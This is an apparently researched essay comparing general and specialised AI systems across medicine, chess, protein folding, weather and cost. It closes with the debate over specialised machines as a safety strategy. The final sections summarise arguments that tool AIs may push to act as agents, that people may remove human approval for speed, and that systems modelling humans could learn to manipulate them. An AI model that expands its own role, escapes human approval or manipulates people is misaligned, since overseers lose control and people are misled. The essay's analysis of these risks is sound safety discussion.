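eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that all three general models beat two medical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate. Gemini scored 97.4% on exam questions, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. On open-ended medical conversations, GPT scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%. The general models also did better on 100 questions from practising doctors.

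Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the opposite. They had 149 doctors compare pairs of answers without knowing which system wrote them, mostly to 620 questions that other doctors had asked OpenEvidence in June 2026. For each system, they calculated

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

On accuracy, OpenEvidence had a win difference of +24.7%, compared with −1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, −2.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −21.1% for GPT-5.5. It also led on usefulness, completeness, source quality and how easily doctors could check its answers.

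Some of this disagreement may come from differences in the questions. Vishwanath's 100 questions came from doctors using an organisation's ChatGPT service, and Feng's 620 came from doctors using OpenEvidence. Doctors may take different questions to different tools, and in each study the kind of system that did better was the kind those doctors were using.

But both studies also used HealthBench, a public set of medical conversations from OpenAI, and their results disagreed there too. In Feng's study, OpenEvidence still had a win difference of +14.1% for accuracy on HealthBench questions. The results probably disagree because the answers were marked differently. HealthBench normally awards points from a fixed list of criteria, while the doctors in Feng's study used their own judgment to choose between two answers.

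Both studies have weaknesses. The researchers in Feng's study have no ties to OpenEvidence, but the company collected their data. It emailed 12,000 doctors, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and the doctors tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. In the peer review file for *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, published in *Nature Medicine*, one reviewer wrote that the first version had "fundamental flaws", but accepted that general models might well score higher on standard benchmarks. On this evidence, neither kind of system has a clear lead in medicine.

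### How much size and date matter

A fairer test compares a specialised model with the general model it came from, since the two are the same size. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) includes this comparison in its test of 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks. The table shows average win rates against other models on the 19 benchmarks with definite right answers.

| General model | Win rate | Medical version | Win rate |
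|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 | MedGemma 4B | 0.378 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 | MedGemma 27B | 0.502 |
| Ling Flash 2.0 | 0.517 | AntAngelMed | 0.552 |

Medical training helped in all three pairs. The last gain is doubtful, because another table in *Medmarks* gives the two models almost equal win rates of 0.487 and 0.489. The medical versions also had more training in total, so the models in each pair are matched in size but not in training compute.

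In the two Gemma pairs, medical training raised the win rate by 0.057 for the smaller model and 0.041 for the larger one. Going from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters raised it by 0.140, roughly two and a half to three and a half times as much. Comparing only MedGemma 4B with Gemma 3 27B could therefore hide the benefit of medical training, because the larger general model wins. The best general model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, had a win rate of 0.663. The MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi told JMIR, a medical journal, that general models often outperform smaller bespoke ones once they are large enough to take in data from specialist fields.

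The general model's age has a similar effect. Baichuan-M2, a medical model with 32 billion parameters, beat the general model it came from by 0.552 to 0.500, partly because it had also learned to reason before answering. But Qwen3 30B-A3B, a newer general model of about the same size, reached 0.559. Baichuan-M2 still beat the newer model on open-ended questions, by 0.476 to 0.413.

Specialising a model doesn't always help, even when size is the same. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) tested biomedical models and the general models they were built from on questions about scientific articles, and found a significant difference in only one pair. Specialising can also help more on some tasks than others. In *PsychiatryBench* (2025), the mid-sized MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at 80.2%. MedGemma did well on multiple-choice questions (87.4%), but on planning a patient's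 care it scored 81.7%, against 96.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Medical training may therefore improve recall of facts more than open-ended reasoning.

### Chess, proteins and weather

In chess, specialised systems win even when they are much smaller and older. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), the best language model to play against a chess engine, o3 on its low-effort setting, had a rating of about 758, slightly above the average player. Ratings vary between leaderboards, and Doroshenko lists one from April 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1869. The chess engine Stockfish is at 3653, according to *LLMs vs Traditional Chess Engines* (2026), a compilation of published figures. If all these ratings were on one scale, the weaker player's expected score per game would be

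1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. For a gap of 1,784 points, this is about one point in 29,000 games.

Stockfish looks ahead through millions of positions, but that can't fully explain why it plays chess better than language models. A Google DeepMind network with only 270 million parameters has a rating of 2895 without looking ahead. The network is a transformer, like most language models, so their design doesn't explain the gap either. It differs from them mainly in its training data, which consisted of chess positions that Stockfish had evaluated.

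Protein folding gives the clearest current measurement. Folding programs predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from the order of its amino acids. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked four recent chat models to write out, without tools, the position of one atom per amino acid. They compared the answers with the known shapes of 180 proteins and protein segments. The TM-score measures how similar two shapes are, with 1 being a perfect match.

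| System | FoldBench | CASP16 | Recent structures from early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random chain | 0.149 | 0.141 | 0.138 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.158 | 0.178 | 0.147 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.197 | 0.187 | 0.162 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.213 | 0.196 | 0.196 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.208 | 0.224 | 0.198 |
| ESMFold | 0.841 | 0.750 | 0.902 |

The newer systems lost badly to ESMFold, a specialised program from 2023. Chat models may know more about proteins than this test shows, because writing coordinates as text is an awkward way to describe a shape. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026) reports that frontier models do well above chance at identifying functional parts of a protein, but it doesn't compare them with specialised tools.

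ESMFold learned from proteins alone, which also shows that predicting how proteins fold doesn't require human language. The chat models show that a system can have a great deal of general ability without being able to predict folding. This is a double dissociation between systems, but the two abilities could still come to depend on each other in one network that learned both.

Liu and colleagues tried to combine specialised and general systems. In Calpha, a protein model feeds information to Qwen3.5-9B, a general language model, whose internal activity then guides a specialised folding network. Calpha scored 0.821, 0.667 and 0.909 on the same three sets. But Calpha depends on two specialised components, and a version that skipped the language model folded long proteins better. The two versions were trained differently, so the language model may not be the cause. Training on proteins lowered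 Qwen's score on 350 general academic questions from 77.4% to 70.3%, an example of forgetting after fine-tuning.

In another experiment by the same team, protein training improved other abilities. In *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on questions about the shapes of 1,000 proteins, such as whether two amino acids touch. Its average on ten reasoning benchmarks rose from 45.1% to 48.3%, while training on similar questions with made-up or mismatched answers added at most 0.9 points. Yet with a decoder attached, the trained model scored only 0.169 on folding, no better than the untrained model's 0.174. The model may have learned something useful about spatial relations without learning to fold proteins, though the researchers say that gradual adaptation to the answer format could also explain the gain. This training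 was much lighter than Calpha's, which adjusted every parameter in Qwen and used mostly protein data.

Weather forecasting shows the same gap. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) concludes that no language-model agent matches specialised models at numerical prediction. One such specialised model, FuXi, learned from 39 years of reconstructed weather at six-hour intervals, or about 57,000 snapshots. According to *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), FuXi predicts five quantities at each of 13 heights and five more at the surface, or 70 values for every point on its map.

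The data in all three tasks are positions, coordinates or measurements, which ordinary text rarely contains in bulk, and the answers are exact enough for a program to score. Chess has exact rules, so a program can generate as many games as it needs and search through legal moves. Proteins and weather have no exact simulator that takes little compute to run, but both have large archives of observations in a standard form.

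If general models fail at these tasks mainly because they lack data, training on the right data should help even a small language model. *OraclePhys* (2026) supports this with problems in structural mechanics. A Claude Opus model did no better than a 30-line formula, even with 32 worked examples in its prompt. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 4,000 structures scored 0.30 higher. The paper notes that the comparison is asymmetric because the larger model never trained on those structures. The result therefore shows the value of the data, not a limit on what the larger model could learn.

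### What a small model saves

Small models are cheaper to run because each token takes less computation. According to *Exstill* (2026), Belcak and colleagues estimated that serving a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one with 70 to 175 billion parameters. They also estimated that small models could handle 40% to 70% of the calls that three open agent systems make to large models.

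*Domain-Adapted Small Language Models with Hybrid Post-Processing* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to label transcripts, and reports that it matches frontier models on this task. At 10,000 transcripts a day, the GPU costs $134 a day, or about 1.3 cents per transcript. The reported saving over GPT-4o is $3,480 a month, which implies that GPT-4o costs about 2.5 cents per transcript.

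The small model would save money only above about 5,400 transcripts a day, because the GPU costs the same whether it is busy or idle. At 1,000 a day, the small model would cost 13.4 cents per transcript, more than five times as much as GPT-4o.

Building the model also costs money. The dataset had only about 220 examples, so training probably took less than a day on one GPU, which would cost under $134. Staff time would cost much more. If collecting the examples, training the model and testing it took $20,000 of work, the monthly saving would repay this in just under six months. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) cites a team that called its own adaptation cost "negligible", but that may not hold for a company starting without suitable data or staff. *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling* (2026) warns that new general models can quickly make a company's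 own model obsolete, so the company may also have to repeat the work.

It is also doubtful that the small model does the task well. For one label, it answered "pass" in all 53 test cases and was right in 90.6% of them. A program that always answered "pass" without reading the transcript would have had the same accuracy.

Other estimates of the saving vary widely. *Multi-Model Synthetic Training for Mission-Critical Small Language Models* (2025) puts the cost of its small model at $8,400 a year, compared with $2.19 million for GPT-4o. At about 10,000 queries a day, GPT-4o would cost 60 cents per query. That is 24 times the price in the transcript case, presumably because each query includes far more text. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) reports much smaller differences: 10,000 medical cases cost $72 with a small medical model, $110 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $128 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A hospital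 with 10,000 cases a year would save at most $56 a year, less than the cost of an hour of most engineers' time.

A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low price per task. In Warner's tests, the open model GLM 4.7 used more than five times as many tokens as GPT-5.2 and cost more per question than the cheapest frontier models. Specialising can reduce the number of tokens a model uses. The medical model Baichuan-M3 was noticeably cheaper to run than the general model of the same size it came from, because it wrote less before answering.

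### General systems that call specialised tools

A general model can run a protein-folding program instead of predicting a protein's shape itself. Liu and colleagues cite several research agents that call such a program and read its output. The general model chooses the program and interprets both the request and the result, while the accuracy of the predicted shape depends on the program.

Tests of Calpha suggest that recognising when to use a specialised component is fairly easy. Its language model called the folding network for at least 95.5% of requests that needed a structure, across five kinds of wording, and for at most 1.4% of the protein questions that didn't need one. Using what the model knows to improve the prediction is harder. An agent can influence a folding program only through the inputs the program accepts. Liu and colleagues have not yet tested whether instructions or reasoning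 can change the shapes Calpha predicts.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes a similar division of work in weather forecasting, where a specialised model produces the forecast and an agent helps people respond to it. It recommends testing such agents with the forecast held fixed, so that researchers don't mistake better warnings for better predictions.

Small specialised models can also do routine work inside a general system. *Exstill* describes guard models that classify messages and draft models that guess the next few tokens for a larger model. It cites an 8-billion-parameter model, trained to choose among more than 10,000 software tools, that beat a 402-billion-parameter model on a tool-use benchmark.

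Many of the comparisons in this section were therefore between combinations of models and tools. Both o1-ioi and o3 could run the programs they wrote, and Feng's general models could search the web. A general system with ESMFold attached could predict protein structures about as well as ESMFold alone, but the general model would still have to recognise when ESMFold was wrong, which may require some knowledge of proteins.

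## Proposals to build specialised machines instead of general ones

Some researchers think developers should build many specialised machines instead of one that does everything. They argue mainly from a theorem about learning and from limited resources, and some also expect specialised machines to be safer. The theorem gives them little support. The argument from limited resources is better, but its strength depends on how much the tasks have in common.

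### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025 the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he thinks the term refers to human intelligence, which he considers highly specialised and general only in appearance. His main example was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because human memory can't hold enough possible moves.

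Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence usually means the ability to achieve goals in any environment a computer program could simulate. Hassabis used general intelligence in a weaker sense, to mean a system whose design would let it learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He accepted that any finite system must specialise somewhat in the kind of problem it learns from, but argued that brains and large AI models are both approximate Turing machines (idealised computers that can run any program). People play chess imperfectly, but he was more impressed that they had invented it with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

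Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors answered him in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny that people have either kind of intelligence. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they doubt, a person has limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They think we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots, and that even the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards.

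They are right about the tiny fraction, but the same limit applies to every machine. Consider a rule that gives a yes or no answer for each combination of 100 switches. Writing it out in full takes 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) answers, far more than all the world's computers could store, and almost none of these rules can be described much more briefly. So no physical system, general or specialised, could learn most of them. Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines proves just as little, because even very simple devices can run any program if they have unlimited memory, regardless of how fast they learn. His point about what people have invented is stronger, because it concerns what human brains have done with limited resources.

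The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Goldfeder and his co-authors want researchers to aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns something new. Such a system would be very general in Hassabis's sense. They accept that their idea resembles the common view that humans are general because they can specialise in anything, and they mainly object to calling this "general". They want the set of skills that a trained system ends up with to be specialised.

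Goldfeder and colleagues also complain that many definitions of artificial general intelligence are impossible to test because they require an endless list of benchmarks. Measuring the speed of learning only partly avoids this problem, because somebody still has to choose which tasks the system should learn. Goldfeder and colleagues leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

### The no free lunch theorem

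The theorem behind much of this debate dates from the 1990s, when David Wolpert proved a version for learning and, with William Macready, another for optimisation. In the version for learning, if every possible way of labelling a set of items is equally likely, all learners have the same average accuracy on items they haven't seen.

Suppose, for example, that there are three mushrooms, A, B and C, and each is either poisonous or safe. There are eight ways to label them. A learner finds out about A and B and has to guess about C. If A is poisonous and B is safe, two of the eight labellings remain, one with C poisonous and one with C safe. They are equally likely, so any guess is right half the time. The same is true for the other three combinations of A and B, so no learner can do better or worse than a coin toss.

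The result changes if some labellings are more likely than others. For example, "all poisonous" and "all safe" might each have a probability of 35%, and the other six labellings 5% each.

| Learner's guess about C | Accuracy if all labellings are equally likely | Accuracy if regular labellings are likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Same as B | 50% | 80% |
| Opposite of B | 50% | 20% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% |

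The real world seems more like the last column. Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued in 2023 that real data sets are far more regular than random ones, and that neural networks tend towards simple patterns. They found that networks designed for images could also compress data from unrelated domains, and that language models were more likely to generate simple sequences even before training. A single broad assumption, that simple patterns are more likely, may therefore be enough for learning in many domains.

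Goldfeder and colleagues correctly take the theorem to mean that performance depends on assumptions about the problem, but it doesn't follow that medicine needs different assumptions from law. The theorem also compares methods of learning, not the systems those methods produce. The DeepMind chess network and most language models are both transformers, so one design can produce specialists in very different domains. The theorem applies equally to specialised learners. If every way of labelling medical cases were equally likely, a learner designed for medicine would do no better than any other on new patients.

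A weaker argument for specialisation still holds, because knowing the domain in advance can save data. Someone who knows that all three mushrooms belong to one species, and so must have the same label, needs to test only A, while a learner without that knowledge needs more examples. This advantage shrinks as data becomes plentiful. Goldfeder and his co-authors accept this and agree with the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Rich Sutton, that methods which use more computing power tend to beat methods built on expert knowledge. They expect designers of protein-folding systems to need less and less knowledge of proteins, but they think such a system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins. The theorem doesn't establish that benefit, which concerns how best to use limited resources.

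### How far a fixed budget goes

The argument about resources is that a system with finite energy does better on a few tasks than on infinitely many. If the system divides its energy equally among *n* tasks, each gets 1/*n* of it, which approaches zero as *n* grows. But nobody has to build a system for infinitely many tasks. Dividing the energy this way also assumes that nothing a system learns for one task helps with another.

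Suppose instead that each of ten tasks costs 1 unit to learn alone, and that 60% of what each requires is common to all ten. A system that learns *n* of the tasks pays for the common part once, so it costs

0.6 + 0.4*n*

These figures are invented, but they show what the argument depends on.

| Tasks the buyer needs | Separate system for each | One system for just those tasks | One system for all ten |
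|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The general system costs 4.6 times as much as a specialised system for one task. It saves more than half the money for a buyer who needs all ten tasks, and it is cheaper than separate systems for anyone who needs at least five. If the tasks had nothing in common, the general system would cost as much as ten specialised ones. If they shared 90%, it would cost only 1.9 times as much as one.

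Buyers don't usually train their own general system, however. If ten of them each need a different task and split the cost of one system, each pays 0.46 units, less than half the price of a specialist. Companies that sell access to large language models spread their training costs in a similar way. The calculation leaves out running costs, where small specialised models have their clearest advantage.

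It also leaves out interference between tasks. Ten tasks form 45 pairs. If each pair interfered enough to require another 0.12 units of training, the extra training would total 5.4 units and cancel the general system's saving. The multilingual experiments suggest that real savings can be small, since by the *ATLAS* formula one model for 20 languages needs almost as much training compute as two models for ten languages each.

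Goldfeder and his co-authors are more interested in performance than in cost. A developer who spent all 4.6 units on protein folding should get a better folding system than one who spread them over ten tasks. This is convincing as long as more training on proteins keeps improving the result. But the developer might run out of protein data, or find that training on something else helps, so a system built for one task can still be trained on many domains.

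Their best example is AlphaFold, the protein-folding program from Google DeepMind, which was far more accurate than earlier methods. They predict that a system which folds both proteins and laundry won't match a specialist at folding proteins, unless it "internally recovers specialization" by using separate parts for each. That exception makes the prediction hard to refute, because anyone could describe a successful general system as a set of specialists inside. They give mixture-of-experts models as an example of this. But the experts that *RouterInterp* examined handled many unrelated topics, so such models don't necessarily divide their work by subject.

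Another of their arguments is that finding a good plan can take impossibly long in the worst case, but an agent that works in a restricted set of environments can use shortcuts. For instance, a delivery robot that only visits one warehouse could memorise the best routes. However, a general agent could also learn those routes and use them when it was in that warehouse. The difficulty of planning in every possible environment doesn't show that planning in several familiar ones is inefficient.

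### A society of small models

*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) presents a more detailed plan for "domain-specific superintelligence", meaning small language models that each exceed people in one domain. Part of the motivation is energy use. A model is trained once, but it answers questions for as long as people use it, and reasoning models use much more computation per question than earlier ones.

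They also think that large models reason deeply only in mathematics and programming, because those subjects already have exact rules for combining simple ideas into complex ones. For other subjects, they would build such a structure before training, such as a knowledge graph, which is a network of entities joined by labelled links. A medical graph might record that drug A blocks enzyme B, and that enzyme B breaks down drug C. A program can follow these two links to write a question about what happens when a patient takes A and C together, and the reasoning that leads to the answer.

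A small graph can produce many training examples this way. A graph with 1,000 entities and five outgoing links from each contains 5,000 facts, 25,000 two-step chains and 125,000 three-step chains. If the graph is correct, the examples are also more reliable than text written freely by another language model.

Belova's team would connect the specialists in a "society" to handle questions that cross domains. A front-end model would split each question into parts, send them to the appropriate specialists and combine the answers. The researchers compare this to human society, in which people with narrow expertise cooperate. They cite evidence that networks made of modules can learn from far fewer examples when the modules match the parts of a task. A task with ten independent parts and two settings for each has 1,024 combinations, but a learner with a module for each part only has to learn two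 settings per module. They add that ordinary networks can also learn to recombine parts if they are large enough and their training data covers the possibilities well.

The front-end model is a weak point. Given a question about a hospital's liability for a drug error, it has to separate the medical parts from the legal ones and detect any conflict between the specialists' answers. Mistakes can also accumulate. If the front end divides the question correctly 95% of the time and each of three specialists is right 95% of the time, all four steps succeed only 81% of the time, assuming errors are independent and go uncorrected.

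Building the graphs may be harder still. Belova and colleagues note that earlier rule-based systems often depended on people entering knowledge by hand and did poorly on open-ended tasks. Their own approach could have the same problem in subjects such as history or management, where experts disagree about the basic facts and links. The proposal also relies on some general training, because it includes adapting existing small language models to a domain, and those models have usually learned from broad text. If such specialists succeeded, they would show that a small system can keep broad skills, but not that a system can learn medicine without them.

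### Drexler's bounded services

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed specialised systems mainly for safety. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, written for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2015) considers AI that can already improve other AI but whose workings nobody understands. He suggests using this ability to make a system smaller instead of smarter. "MDL" stands for minimum description length, the length of the shortest description of a system.

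Under the plan, the AI first rewrites itself as the most compact program that can still learn a wide range of subjects. Facts take up space and are easy to teach later, so the compact version should lose most of them. A program that has lost its Chinese vocabulary, for example, can't work it out from general principles and has to see some Chinese to recover it. Developers then teach each copy of the program one specialty and record what it has read. They can compress each specialist again to remove its ability to learn, and restart it from a saved state after every task so that it doesn't accumulate information.

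One of Drexler's examples is a system that designs hypersonic aircraft but has no information about politics. For engineering, he would combine several specialised systems. One would talk to users and sketch ideas with them, another would turn their wishes into a formal specification, and others would generate designs, test them in simulations and store the good ones in a catalogue.

The plan depends on separating the ability to learn from knowledge of any subject. Drexler thinks machine learning already does this, because a short training program can produce a network with a huge amount of learned content. But a newly created network learns slowly. Much of a language model's ability to pick up new tasks quickly seems to come from pretraining on broad text, so removing the facts might weaken that ability. The experiments with abstract training data slightly support Drexler, since that data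 improved some kinds of reasoning without teaching any facts, though only in small models.

By 2019, Drexler put less emphasis on limiting what a system knows. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of services such as translation, design and programming. One of these services would be developing new services, so the collection could become general without any single system that pursued its own long-term goals.

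Drexler's main example is translation, a specialised task that draws on general knowledge. A translation system takes in one text, produces another, and is then finished. Knowing more about chemistry, history or psychology would improve its translations, but Drexler sees no reason why it should make the system plan anything beyond them.

This version would work even if abilities were completely entangled, because it doesn't require removing any of them. The 2015 plan needs abilities to be separable, since it would train a machine in aircraft design but not in politics. But the broad translator lacks the safeguard of limited knowledge. If it has enough knowledge of chemistry to translate a paper on nerve agents well, someone who can retrain it or bypass its interface may be able to use that knowledge for something else. Drexler includes misuse by "bad actors" among the risks of his model.

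### Can specialists stay specialised?

Specialised machines may also become general once people connect them. In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong (2014) calls this his standard argument for why AI could be dangerous, although he doubts that very different systems are easy to combine. He illustrates the doubt with an imaginary AI whose power is the product of its separate scores for social, spatial and scientific intelligence. (He is not the Armstrong of the experiments on switching off neurons.)

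| System | Scores | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| Partial specialist | 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
| Social specialist | 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |
| Social and spatial specialists, poorly connected | 21, 21, 5 | 2,205 |
| Social and spatial specialists, perfectly connected | 100, 100, 5 | 50,000 |

If the first three systems took equal effort to build, the social specialist would be the best choice. Armstrong supposes that connecting it to a spatial specialist would produce the fourth system, which is weaker than the social specialist alone. The last row is added here for comparison. With perfect connections, the pair would be 20 times as powerful as either specialist, so its power depends almost entirely on how well the parts work together.

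Commenters on Armstrong's post pointed out that good methods exist for combining several predictors of the same thing. He replied that the hard part is combining systems that do different things, such as a program with social skills and one that predicts the stock market. Language models have probably made this easier since 2014, because they can pass requests and results between programs in ordinary words or code. Another commenter argued that a purely narrow tool becomes dangerous as soon as a person uses it, because the person supplies the general intelligence. On that view, keeping the machines separate isn't enough to make them safe.

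Drexler acknowledged in 2015 that his techniques can't ensure safety by themselves, because people could combine safe specialists into a system with unconstrained abilities. His plan therefore needs limits on how the specialists are connected as well as on what each one knows.

A different objection is that people won't be satisfied with systems that only give advice. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that "agents", which act on their own, will outcompete "tools", which only answer questions, partly because agents are faster. If a person's approval takes up half the time needed for each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. Companies and armies will be tempted to remove the person to avoid that limit.

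Gwern also argues that acting helps a system learn. Suppose a chemical becomes toxic at some dose between 0 and 1,000 milligrams, and a program has to find the threshold to within one milligram. A program that can choose which doses to test can halve the range each time and finish in ten tests, while one that has to learn from randomly chosen doses will usually need more than a thousand. An agent can also choose not to act, so given enough experience, it should do at least as well as a tool on any task.

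The post *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool AI might recommend being used as an agent. If someone asks it for the most effective plan within their resources, those resources include the AI, so the best plan may be one that the AI carries out itself.

These are good reasons to doubt that AI will remain purely advisory, but not to expect it to be general. AlphaGo, one of Gwern's own examples, improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. It was an agent, because it chose its own moves and learned from the results, but it could only play Go. Drexler's services can also include agents with limited tasks. Pressure towards generality would have to come from something else, such as tasks that cross many domains or the cost of maintaining hundreds of separate systems.

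### Leaving out a dangerous domain

Specialisation could also make AI safer by leaving out one ability while keeping most of the others. In 2019 the AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued for more work on advanced AI that has no models of humans and so can't predict what people will think or do. A system that understands people could learn to manipulate them. And if developers train a system to produce what people approve of, human approval is no longer an independent check on whether it is safe. A system without models of humans might still be useful for problems in physics or engineering.

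The proposal works only if the useful abilities don't depend on the missing one. For example, removing knowledge of people would have to do little damage to engineering ability. There is some evidence that this is possible. ESMFold predicts the shapes of proteins without having learned anything about people. In language models, altering the neurons most important for social reasoning did little harm in other domains, but it probably also left most of the models' social ability intact.

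The system must also be unable to recover the missing ability from what it does learn. The protein models trained without data on viruses still learned something about viral proteins from other proteins, and an engineering system could learn about people from the things they make. The height of a door handle reflects the height of its users, and a safety manual describes the mistakes people tend to make. Kumar and Garrabrant recognised that a system might implicitly form models of humans even if nobody intended it to.

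Filtering out dangerous biology did no apparent harm to performance on other subjects, but most text has nothing to do with dangerous biology. People write almost all text for other people, and predicting it well means predicting what people would say. A filter that removed everything informative about people would leave very little to train a language model on. The system would probably have to learn from measurements, simulations and formal mathematics instead, and it might be unable to understand a request in ordinary language.

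Drexler's engineering design suggests a way round this. One component would understand the users, and the others would do the engineering without any model of humans. But every request would pass through the first component, so the safety of the arrangement would depend on what it could pass on. Filtering the training data would not be enough to keep the engineering components ignorant of people, because a system can use information it never learned in training, as the models trained without dangerous biology did when they were given a passage to read.
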